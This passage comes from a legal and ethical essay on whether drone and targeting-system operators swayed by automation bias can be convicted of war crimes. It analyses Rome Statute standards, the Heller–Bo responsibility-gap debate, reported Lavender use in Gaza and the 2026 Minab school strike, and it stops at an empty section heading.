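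A prosecutor might also argue that an operator who approves many attacks could be practically certain that some civilians will die. If 5% of a drone's labels are wrong, and the errors are independent, an operator who approves 100 of them has a 99% chance of approving at least one wrong one. However, the crime consists of directing a particular attack, and each time the operator still has good reason to think that the vehicle is military. Counting attacks together would also expose almost anyone who fights a long war to prosecution, because some mistakes are inevitable.

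The drafters set a lower standard for some other crimes. Under the Elements of Crimes, someone who recruits a child soldier is guilty if they "should have known" that the child was under 15. The crime of attacking civilians has no such wording.

### Excessive harm to civilians

Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers attacks that the perpetrator knows will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It adds little in the original hypothetical, because the trusting operator expects to destroy an enemy vehicle and harm no civilians. Coco therefore changes the facts so that the vehicle is military, but the drone fails to detect civilians nearby and nobody takes them into account.

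An operator who does not know about the civilians cannot know that killing them would be excessive. Footnote 37 of the Elements of Crimes also requires prosecutors to prove that the accused personally made this value judgement, which they need not do for most crimes that involve one. The court, however, assesses the judgement in light of the information that the accused had. Coco thinks an operator affected by automation bias will probably not have made any such judgement.

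The footnote could also protect an operator who knows the facts. Suppose the software estimates that 12 civilians will die and marks the attack as acceptable. The operator reads the estimate but relies on the software's marking and approves the attack without considering whether 12 deaths would be excessive. On a literal reading of the footnote, this operator has not committed the crime. If the estimate were 300 deaths for one truck, a court could infer that the operator recognized the harm as excessive, but the inference would be much weaker for 12.

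### An honest mistake does not have to be reasonable

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. Some scholars consider the provision redundant, because a court could not convict someone who lacked the mental element anyway. Coco describes such a mistake as a "failure-of-proof" defence, in which the accused argues that the prosecution has not proved every element of the crime.

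The operator's mistake is different from an excuse such as duress, which Article 31 of the Rome Statute recognizes. A person who kills because of a threat of imminent death may have every mental state the crime requires, but can avoid responsibility if they acted necessarily and reasonably to escape the threat. The trusting operator does not need an excuse, because the mistake means that no crime has been proven.

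The operator therefore does not have to show that the bias was irresistible, that most competent people would have made the same mistake, or even that the mistake was reasonable. Coco says that the ICC would assess the mistake subjectively, so an operator who ignored obvious signs that the car was civilian, but honestly believed otherwise, would still lack the required knowledge. A court could acquit this operator without considering whether a careful person would have resisted the bias.

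A very unreasonable belief can still hurt the defence, because judges may infer that the operator is lying about having held it. Experiments on automation bias would help an accused operator rebut that inference. Nearly all of Mosier's pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, although they had displays that could have shown them it was false. A defence lawyer could use that result to show that competent people form such beliefs. The operator doesn't need to prove that anyone would have done the same, but evidence of this would support the claim that the belief was honest.

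An operator who approves an attack on one civilian while believing that the machine is aiming at another still intends to attack a civilian, so the mistake does not excuse the operator. Mistakes of law are treated differently from mistakes of fact. If the software correctly labels a car as belonging to a civilian official, but the operator wrongly thinks that killing civilian officials is legal, that belief is generally no defence. Labels such as "valid target" could cause difficulty because they combine a factual claim with a legal conclusion, and it may be unclear which part the operator got wrong.

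The Statute's intoxication rule takes account of earlier fault, but it cannot substitute for knowledge that an operator never had. Under that rule, severe intoxication can be an excuse, but not for people who chose to become intoxicated despite the risk that they would then commit a crime. An operator who knew about automation bias and did nothing to prepare for it is somewhat similar, but the rule only takes away an excuse. Article 22 also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

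### Wilful blindness and recklessness

The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed reading "knowledge" in Article 30 to include wilful blindness. Under the definition Coco quotes, people are wilfully blind if they realize that something is highly probable but deliberately avoid confirming it so that they can later deny knowing. As of 2023, no ICC judgment had adopted this reading.

Wilful blindness would not apply to the trusting operator, who leaves the camera closed because checking seems pointless rather than out of fear of what it will show. It might not apply to the doubting operator either, since a 30% chance is hardly a high probability. Coco observes that even if a court accepted wilful blindness as knowledge, the prosecution might still be unable to prove that the operator intended to attack civilians.

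Recklessness is a more promising standard for prosecutors. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to wilfully attack civilians if the attack causes death or serious injury. Under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers recklessness, which means accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this broader approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo.

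By this standard the doubting operator is probably guilty, but the commentary's wording leaves open how large the risk must be. Anyone who knows that a drone is sometimes wrong accepts some risk of hitting civilians with every attack they approve. If that were enough, every approval by an informed operator would be reckless, including those that hit real military vehicles. A workable rule must require that the risk was serious and unjustified. Accepting a 5% chance of error may be justified when the target is about to fire on a town, but a 30% chance is much harder to justify if the drone could circle for another few minutes.

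The trusting operator never noticed the risk, so would probably still be acquitted unless the legal system counts failing to notice a risk as recklessness. Bo reaches a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). Bo favours an interpretation that would let courts convict people who knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians, but concedes that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because automation changes the conditions in which people perceive and think about risks.

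### Negligence

Negligence is the first of these standards under which the trusting operator could be guilty. Under section 2.02(2)(d) of the US Model Penal Code, the risk must have been substantial and unjustifiable, and the operator's failure to notice it must have been a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The Code does not define war crimes, but Coco uses it to show how a state could write an offence for operators.

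Suppose the drone's camera showed mattresses piled on the roof of the car, and the operator had several minutes to decide but approved the attack after ten seconds. The operator truthfully says that the car looked like a military vehicle. Under the Rome Statute, that is probably enough for a defence. Under the Model Penal Code, the court would also ask how visible the mattresses were, how much time remained, and what the operator knew about the drone's errors. Automation bias would then help explain the mistake, and the court would have to decide whether the operator should have resisted it.

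The experiments matter here because a court has to decide what care a reasonable operator takes. A court that compared the operator with Skitka's students, who obeyed 65% of wrong instructions, might not find the error gross. The same error would look much worse compared with the record of the West Point cadets, who followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve. Neither figure should settle the question, because a common habit can still be careless. But if nearly all well-trained operators would have missed the mattresses, it is hard to call missing them a gross deviation from reasonable care.

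English law's general concept of negligence has no such threshold, according to Coco. It requires only that someone fell below the standard of a reasonable person by taking an unjustifiable risk. It can include cases of "constructive notice", where the law treats the person as having known. An operator who received a bulletin about the drone's errors but never read it might have had constructive notice of them.

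The table gives the probable results for an operator who approved the attack. The row on excessive harm uses Coco's changed facts, in which the vehicle really is military and there are undetected civilians nearby.

| Standard | What the prosecution must prove | Trusting operator | Doubting operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking civilians (Rome Statute, Articles 8(2)(b)(i) and 30) | The operator knew that the people were civilians and intended to attack them | Not guilty | Not guilty unless practically certain that they were civilians |
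| The same crime, if courts accepted wilful blindness | The operator thought it highly probable that they were civilians and avoided finding out | Not guilty | Knowledge is possible, but intent may still be missing |
| Excessive harm (Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv)) | The operator knew that the harm would be clearly excessive, having made that judgement | Not guilty | Not guilty unless the operator actually judged the expected harm excessive |
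| Recklessness (Red Cross commentary, *Galić*) | The operator foresaw the risk to civilians and accepted it | Not guilty, unless unnoticed risks count | Probably guilty if the risk was serious and unjustified |
| Negligence (Model Penal Code) | The operator should have noticed the risk, and failing to do so was a gross deviation from reasonable care | Guilty if the failure was gross | Guilty if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable |

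In the first four rows, the operator's honest belief usually prevents a conviction, even if the operator should have known better. The last row is the only one where the outcome for an operator who trusted the machine depends on how reasonable that belief was.

### When training can prove awareness

For negligence, a training record helps to establish what a reasonable operator in that position would have noticed. For recklessness, it is only evidence of what this operator was actually thinking, and the content of the training is very important for that purpose.

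A general warning about automation bias is weak evidence that an operator saw the risk in a particular strike, because the operator can believe the warning and still have no doubt about the label on the screen. A warning about a specific error is better evidence. Suppose an operator passed a test on Monday about the drone's tendency to mislabel loaded roof racks as rocket launchers, and on Tuesday approved an attack on a car with a loaded roof rack. The ICC's rules allow judges to infer knowledge from the circumstances, and a court applying a recklessness standard could reasonably infer that the operator saw the risk.

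Even this inference can fail. Mosier's pilots knew that the fire message alone was not enough, but this does not show that they thought of the rule at the time, and some remembered confirming evidence that had never appeared. An operator could pass a training test one day and the next day see a rocket launcher because the system had labelled an object as one. The bias would then have removed the awareness that the training was supposed to provide.

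Evidence from the time of the attack is therefore more convincing than a certificate. If the operator zoomed in on the roof, asked a colleague about it or said "that could be a family" over a recorded radio channel, it is hard for them to claim that the thought never occurred to them. Coco mentions a proposal to make operators explain in full why they accepted or did not veto a machine's decision. These explanations would be better evidence, and writing them might make some operators notice a problem. A tick-box would be less useful, because operators might soon tick it as automatically as they accept the labels.

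However, if operators can be convicted only when they had conscious doubts, they have a reason not to check and to keep any doubts to themselves. A negligence standard reduces that problem because an operator who fails to notice an obvious risk can also be guilty.

Earlier malfunctions are another source of awareness. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they went on using a weapon they knew had behaved unpredictably, especially if that behaviour had violated the laws of war. His argument is convincing about the decision to keep using the weapon, but less convincing about a trusting operator's decision to approve a particular attack, because someone who knows that a drone made a mistake last week can still be sure that it is right today.

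### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

Writers on autonomous weapons often call this problem the responsibility gap. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes it as a situation in which a person relies on an algorithm and nobody has the mental state the crime requires. Critics of these weapons cite the gap as a reason to ban them.

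Heller replies that the same gap already exists when human soldiers make mistakes. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it to be an enemy tank, has not committed a war crime. Neither has a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral after mistaking them for Taliban fighters, nor a soldier who shoots a child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade. In Heller's view, this holds even if their beliefs were grossly negligent. The gap is a reason to object to autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than people do, and Heller expects them to become better than people at complying with the laws of war.

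Heller also argues that involving many people can make it easier to hold someone responsible. Suppose a weapon misidentifies police uniforms as military ones and kills a group of police officers. The person who activated it may not have known this could happen, but the programmer who tested it may have known, and a court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

Bo answered Heller in 2025, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She accepts that the law already leaves many mistakes in war unpunished, but not that this is inevitable. Her main objection is that comparing a machine's errors with a soldier's misses how errors actually occur, because armed forces mostly combine people with machines. Programmers' choices and assumptions affect what a system identifies as a target, and the system's output then affects what the operator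 believes. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier events in the system made inevitable. She also doubts that anyone could make the comparison, since statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

Heller is right about the current law. Article 32 does not distinguish between a soldier who misjudges a vehicle by eye and one who accepts a machine's label, and Bo does not claim that it does. A US air strike in October 2015 also supports Heller's account of current practice. Drake describes in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* how the crew of an AC-130 gunship, looking for a Taliban compound in Kunduz, Afghanistan, received coordinates that led to an empty field. They searched by eye, found a similar-looking building and attacked it. The building was a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, and 42 people died. An internal investigation judged the attack unintentional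 and not a war crime. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and nobody faced prosecution.

The same case supports Bo's complaint that the word "mistake" can hide preventable failures. Senior officials confirmed the building's coordinates without the required check against their list of protected sites. Drake calls the AC-130 semi-autonomous, but these officials were deferring to the crew, much as an operator defers to a label. The fact that human soldiers leave the same gap is a poor reason to accept it.

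An invented example shows where Heller and Bo differ. Suppose that soldiers working without a machine hit civilians by honest mistake in 40 of every 1,000 attacks, and that soldiers using a decision-support system do so in 25. By Heller's test, the system makes the gap smaller. But suppose the operators could have prevented 10 of those 25 mistakes by checking a camera image. Under the Rome Statute, nobody is criminally liable for those 10 either, and Bo thinks the law should change so that someone is. Both positions are reasonable, because Heller asks whether the weapon makes matters worse, while Bo is concerned with whether the law is good enough.

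The number of mistaken attacks matters as well as the rate. If the system lets the same force carry out 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, mistaken attacks rise from 40 to 75, although each attack is less likely to be a mistake. Heller's test should count both. Bo is right that the data are missing, but the comparison is still meaningful. Skitka compared people working with and without an aid, and found that those with it did better when it worked and worse when it failed. Armed forces could run similar trials with operators instead of students.

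Bo expects the law to move towards standards based on knowledge of risk, and towards punishing people who fail to supervise or intervene. She wrote in 2025 that nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems, so courts had not yet tested the idea. Such a change would cover an operator who doubted the machine. But the reasoning in her 2021 article implies that it would usually not cover an operator who trusted the machine, and that only a negligence offence or strict liability would.

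Negligence liability could lead courts to blame the person nearest to the machine for errors that began elsewhere, a risk Bo also warns about. The trusting operator is the easiest person to identify and may have had the least influence over how the drone labelled vehicles. The Model Penal Code's test would let a court take some of this into account, because it judges operators by their own situation and what they knew. But the court would judge only the operator's share of the error, and an acquittal would again leave nobody responsible unless the law also reached the people who built the system or sent it into use.

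## Lavender in Gaza: quick approval of machine-generated targets

Coco's hypothetical operator approves one strike on one car. In the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an Israeli officer described approving dozens of machine-generated targets a day, with an error rate the army knew in advance. The targets came from Lavender, which officers describe as software that marks people as suspected militants. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) consider this war by far the best-documented case of such systems in use. But most of the detail comes from unnamed sources, and the Israeli military denies the main claims.

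### What the officers described

*‘Lavender’*, Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The software learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched surveillance data for other people who shared them. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

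In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that someone was a senior militant before the air force could bomb that person's home. The sources said the army dropped this requirement for suspected junior militants about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found about 90% of them correct. From then on, the army essentially told officers to treat Lavender's output as an order, and they did not have to check why it had flagged someone or look at the raw intelligence.

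The only remaining check was whether the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a machine error. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he could check this by listening to the person's voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval", and another source called the staff a "rubber stamp".

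According to B., Lavender's most common mistake was to mark the son, brother or other man to whom a militant had given his phone. The check for a male voice could not catch this mistake, so an officer who did it perfectly would have approved most of the same wrong targets as one who skipped it.

The 20 seconds covered only part of the decision, because a strike also needed an estimate of how many civilians it would kill. But Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and usually bombed these men at home at night, when their families were there.

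### The Israeli military's account

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It says a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must assess the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

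The IDF calls it "completely false" that its systems autonomously select targets. This only partly answers the allegation, since Abraham's sources said that people approved the targets but hardly checked them. The rest of the statement mostly describes what the IDF's rules require. Officers ignoring those rules would not explain the conflict between the two accounts, because the sources said that the army had permitted them to skip the independent assessment.

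An earlier statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), went further and denied that the IDF uses AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to believe, because in a 2023 lecture that Abraham quotes, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people make the final decisions. Three people familiar with the systems later told The Washington Post that Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group.

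### The Washington Post's reporting

The Post's investigation, published in December 2024, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people. Two said that analysts originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Many analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites. Vetting took between three minutes and five hours.

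Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote to their West Point paper. They write that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

The Post's evidence supports the second claim better than the first. Requiring one piece of intelligence instead of two is a decision by commanders about how much certainty they need. But the Post also reports that at times the only check was that the target was male, which matches what B. said. An intelligence officer told the Post that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person thought it acceptable in wartime to cut the work in half, but added that "they sometimes cut all the work".

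Practice most likely varied between units and over time. Some targets got hours of review and others got seconds. The poorly trained soldiers do not fit Kahn and colleagues' reading well, because their failure to corroborate looks more like a result of bad training than of a confidence level anyone chose.

The Post also casts doubt on how much protection the later stages of approval gave. Former senior officials said that commanders could not tell from intelligence reports whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from people. Not knowing that a machine proposed a target keeps a commander from being biased towards the machine, but also from allowing for its known errors.

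### What is still disputed

The IDF and the officers disagree about whether Lavender's output and a check of the target's sex were ever enough to approve someone for attack. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile their accounts. As Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise his view, the army intended Lavender as a store of intelligence but may in practice have used it to validate targets. This would explain why the IDF describes a database and the officers describe a kill list, but it would not make the IDF's claims about independent review true.

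It is also unclear how long the quick approvals lasted. Abraham's sources said the army authorised them about two weeks into the war. But one source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If both accounts are exactly right, the army authorised quick approvals just as the bombing they were meant for ended. Another source said that some weeks later, when Israeli ground forces entered Gaza, the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The number of strikes that followed a 20-second check is therefore unknown. The figure of 37,000 counts the people Lavender marked, not the strikes.

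*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Even the army may not know how often its strikes killed the wrong person. Abraham's sources say it stopped checking whether strikes on junior targets had killed the intended man.

### Ten errors in 100 approvals

The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 10% figure, if right, is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. It already reflects the base rate, and an officer can apply it directly to each name on the list.

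An officer who approves 100 of these targets should expect about ten to be mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is about 1 in 38,000. The officer does not know which targets are wrong, and can reasonably believe that each man is probably a militant while knowing that there is a one in ten chance that the man is not.

Unlike Coco's trusting operator, an officer who has the 10% figure in mind knows that each approval carries a serious risk, and is reckless if that risk was unjustified. Such an officer may still be innocent of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, since a 10% doubt is far from practical certainty.

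Automation bias is a poor defence for this officer, because the army had measured the risk and the officer knew the figure. Someone who approves dozens of targets a day and talks about mistakes as a percentage is unlikely to feel certain about each man.

Whether the risk was justified depends partly on how much effort it would have taken to reduce it. If 10 percent of targets were misidentified and a ten-minute check caught half of those errors, checking 100 targets would take about 17 hours and prevent five mistaken strikes. If ten other people were in each house, as in an example from one of Abraham's sources, those five strikes would have endangered 55 people, none of them the militant the army was looking for.

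One source defended the policy, arguing that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, because "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". This argument would be strong if delay let junior militants kill Israeli soldiers. But another source thought them so unimportant that he called them "garbage targets". If they mattered that little, the army could have waited while someone checked.

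The true error rate may also have been higher than 10%, depending on how the staff defined an error. Abraham says that they checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If the staff counted such people as correct results, the share who were not militants was above 10%. Chance variation matters little by comparison, since a sample of 300 people would have a margin of error of only about three percentage points.

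Officers also changed the threshold. B. said that when they ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores, and that the machine then sometimes produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply to a lower one. Suppose 1,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are wrongly marked. If lowering the threshold adds 500 people, of whom 40% are wrongly marked, the error rate for the whole list doubles to 20%. An officer who lowered the threshold should have realised that they could no longer rely on the 90% result.

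### Bias, workload or policy

A 20-second approval has at least three possible explanations: the officer may have trusted the machine too much, had no time to check, or followed a policy that accepted the errors. If a sceptical officer with no automation bias, doing the same job, would also have approved the target in 20 seconds, bias is not the main explanation.

There is some evidence of automation bias in the use of Lavender. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) uses Lavender as a case study of what it calls an "illusion of human control", and argues that the design of such systems can lead people to accept recommendations uncritically. B. said of Lavender that "it has proven itself", and that officers checked more at first and then came to rely on it, which is how automation complacency would develop. But he also said that everyone there had lost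 people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That may be a fair comparison between the machine and a grieving colleague, but it does not justify using the machine without a careful human check.

If automation bias was the main cause, the officer had the time and authority to check but did not, and is at fault for skipping the check, like the trained operator who never opened the camera. The machine's good record and the habit of relying on it justify some leniency.

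If workload caused the quick checks, more of the blame would fall on the people who set the pace. B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". Yet his own figures suggest that time was not the only problem. If "dozens" of targets a day meant 60, his 20-second checks took 20 minutes in total. At three minutes each, the shortest vetting time the Post reports, they would have taken three hours, and at five hours each, 300 hours. Workload explains why he could not investigate every target fully, but it explains the 20-second check only if other duties filled most of his day.

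The army also created the time pressure itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute because a missile seemed to be coming at them, but no such threat forced a quick decision about a suspected junior militant asleep at home. A superior who imposed a deadline cannot use it as an excuse, though a junior analyst working under it still can. The analyst may also have found it hard to object. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that the intelligence unit's focus on technology had eroded a "culture of warning" in which low-level analysts could easily take their concerns to top commanders.

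One of Abraham's sources could not use this excuse, because he had time to spare. When the number of attacks fell, he put more people at risk by adding about 1,200 to a system that tracked when targets were at home. He said he did this "totally of my own accord", and later thought someone more senior should have made such a serious decision.

Policy best explains most of the testimony. According to one source, "mistakes were treated statistically", and the protocol was to go ahead even when unsure that the machine was right. On this account, commanders decided that a 90% success rate was good enough. A sceptical officer would have approved the same targets, including the ten mistakes in 100, because the army did not ask for anything more.

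David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, favoured this kind of explanation. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. But that limit was for bystanders, so it does not prove that commanders also accepted a 10% chance of choosing the wrong man.

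Kahn and colleagues regard worries about AI decision-support systems as mostly worries about human error, unless an army's procedures tell operators to follow the algorithm without thinking critically. Abraham's sources describe such procedures. If the sources are right, Lavender is also a weak example of automation bias on Kahn and colleagues' view. But commanders would then be more to blame than if their officers had merely been careless.

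Such a policy also changes the officer's excuse. The officer cannot claim to have been misled by the machine, because the army had measured its error rate and accepted it. It may be true that anyone would have done the same, but only because the army told everyone to do it. The officer can say that superiors who knew more about the war had judged the risk acceptable. That substantially mitigates the fault of a junior analyst who knew only the 90% figure. It does much less to excuse B., a senior officer who knew that men were handing their phones to relatives and that the one remaining check would not reveal it.

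## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake seems to have begun in American intelligence records, years before any targeting software used them, whereas the officers who described Lavender said that the system itself marked the wrong people. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the decision comes from leaks.

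### The strike

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). American analysts therefore had at least nine years to update their records.

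The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. UN investigators later counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base. They found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and that the second killed many children who had moved to the upper floor. These details come from a summary of the UN report by YAC News, a human-rights campaign site, titled *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

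The UN investigators reported at least 156 deaths. Iranian state media reported 168, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175. Iranian officials counted around 120 schoolchildren among the dead. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

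### A thousand targets in a day

The school was one of about 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Much of that speed came from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI decision-support system. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Anthropic's language model Claude is central to Maven, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*, but that does not show that Claude helped choose the school.

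Cooper said that AI tools had cut work that usually takes hours or days to seconds, and that a human always makes the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). The rate at which missiles land, a thousand targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, is a poor guide to how quickly officers approved the targets, so it doesn't show that nobody had time to check them. Buildings don't move, and a country that chooses when to start a war can check its first targets for weeks beforehand. Planners who put a building on a list had no deadline like the Patriot crew's, unless something new came up that morning.

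UN investigators wrote that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If that intelligence was new, officers may have had to decide quickly. New intelligence would also be compatible with an error in old records. An officer who heard that the commander was at the naval base might have looked up the base's buildings in those records and found the school listed among them. This is only a guess.

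Maven's accuracy in identifying objects, which some critics point to, probably has little to do with Minab. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. But the missiles at Minab hit the building they were aimed at. The error concerned what the building was for, and better object recognition might not have corrected it. The same article gives a more worrying figure for an experimental Air Force targeting system, which in 2021 was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. An officer who sees a high confidence score next to a recommendation has an apparently good reason to accept it. It is not publicly known what Maven displayed about the age or reliability of its information on the school.

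### What the investigators reportedly found

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show the school's conversion to civilian use. The article adds that the site was on an AI-generated target list. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that in March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI.

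In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's title overstates this, because overreliance on AI was one of four factors and the Pentagon has not publicly assigned blame. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

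CNN's sources placed more of the blame on commanders. They said that senior officers, for "expediency", had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran, and that this led directly to the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises these claims along with CNN's July report on the investigation. An official told CNN that the mistakes went back years.

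The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times story, describes a missed note that identified the site as a school. It also describes flaws in the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps much of the information the military uses to choose targets, and a delay in moving from one database to another. If the note existed, someone in the American system knew the building was a school, and "outdated" intelligence is only part of the explanation. The case would then resemble the Vincennes, where several consoles showed the correct altitude but the screens the captain was watching did not.

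All of these accounts depend on unnamed officials, and the accounts are not fully independent of each other. The Decoder mentions a response that the DIA gave to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times story may be largely Bloomberg's reporting. Officials also have obvious reasons to blame a machine, or people in another office. Still, the accounts agree that the intelligence was old, and the UN investigators cited outside organisations that thought so too, but the evidence about AI is much weaker.

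### From the database to the approval

The table traces the target from the records to the decision to fire. Every entry in the middle column is a reported claim except the last, which is an inference from general statements about how the military works.

| Stage | What seems to have happened | Did anyone defer to a machine? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence records | Analysts did not record that the school had separated from the base | No |
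| Warnings | Commanders ignored warnings about old data, and a note about the school went unnoticed | Probably not, if the motive was speed |
| Target list | Maven recommended the site | Not yet, but Maven repeated the human error |
| Verification | Staff relied on old satellite images, and cuts had left fewer people to check | Possibly |
| Approval | A person approved the strike | Unknown |

The original failure was human, because someone either did not correct a record or corrected it where others did not look. An officer who trusts such a record defers to the colleagues who wrote it, as the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes deferred to his colleagues' reports. This isn't automation bias, even though the record is on a computer.

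Maven may have made the old information look better supported than it was. An analyst who found the site in the database and then saw it on Maven's list might have counted two sources when there was only one, because Maven had drawn on the same data. The Patriot crew's IFF query had the same flaw. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the strike, but that such systems amplify existing failures. That fits the reports better than the idea that Maven itself misidentified a school as a barracks.

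Automation bias made a difference only if staff had a better source than the database and didn't consult it because Maven had already recommended the site. An officer who distrusted Maven completely but looked the site up in the same database would have found the same wrong entry, and the strike would have gone ahead. A recent satellite image might have been enough to reveal the error. According to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, the building was painted bright blue and pink, and there were sports fields on the asphalt beside it.

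The reported phrase "overreliance on AI" could mean that kind of skipped check. It could equally mean that leaders cut staff and expected software to do work that had taken human analysts hours. That would be a decision about resources, for which different people would be responsible, and psychology experiments on deference have little bearing on it.

Staff might also have made an omission error, if Maven gave no sign that the building could be a school and they took this to mean that there was nothing to check. Even well-trained staff might have made this error, since the warning Skitka tested did not reduce such errors.

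Almost nothing is publicly known about how the strike was approved. Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role because of the pending investigation. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, given Cooper's description of the process, but he was offering an opinion rather than evidence from the inquiry.

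If a person approved the strike, the public record does not show who it was, how long they had to decide or what was on the screen. It also does not show whether they could open a recent image or had been taught how the system tends to fail. Without those facts, nobody outside the investigation can say whether automation bias affected the approval, let alone whether it excuses the person who gave it.

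### What ignored warnings do to the plea

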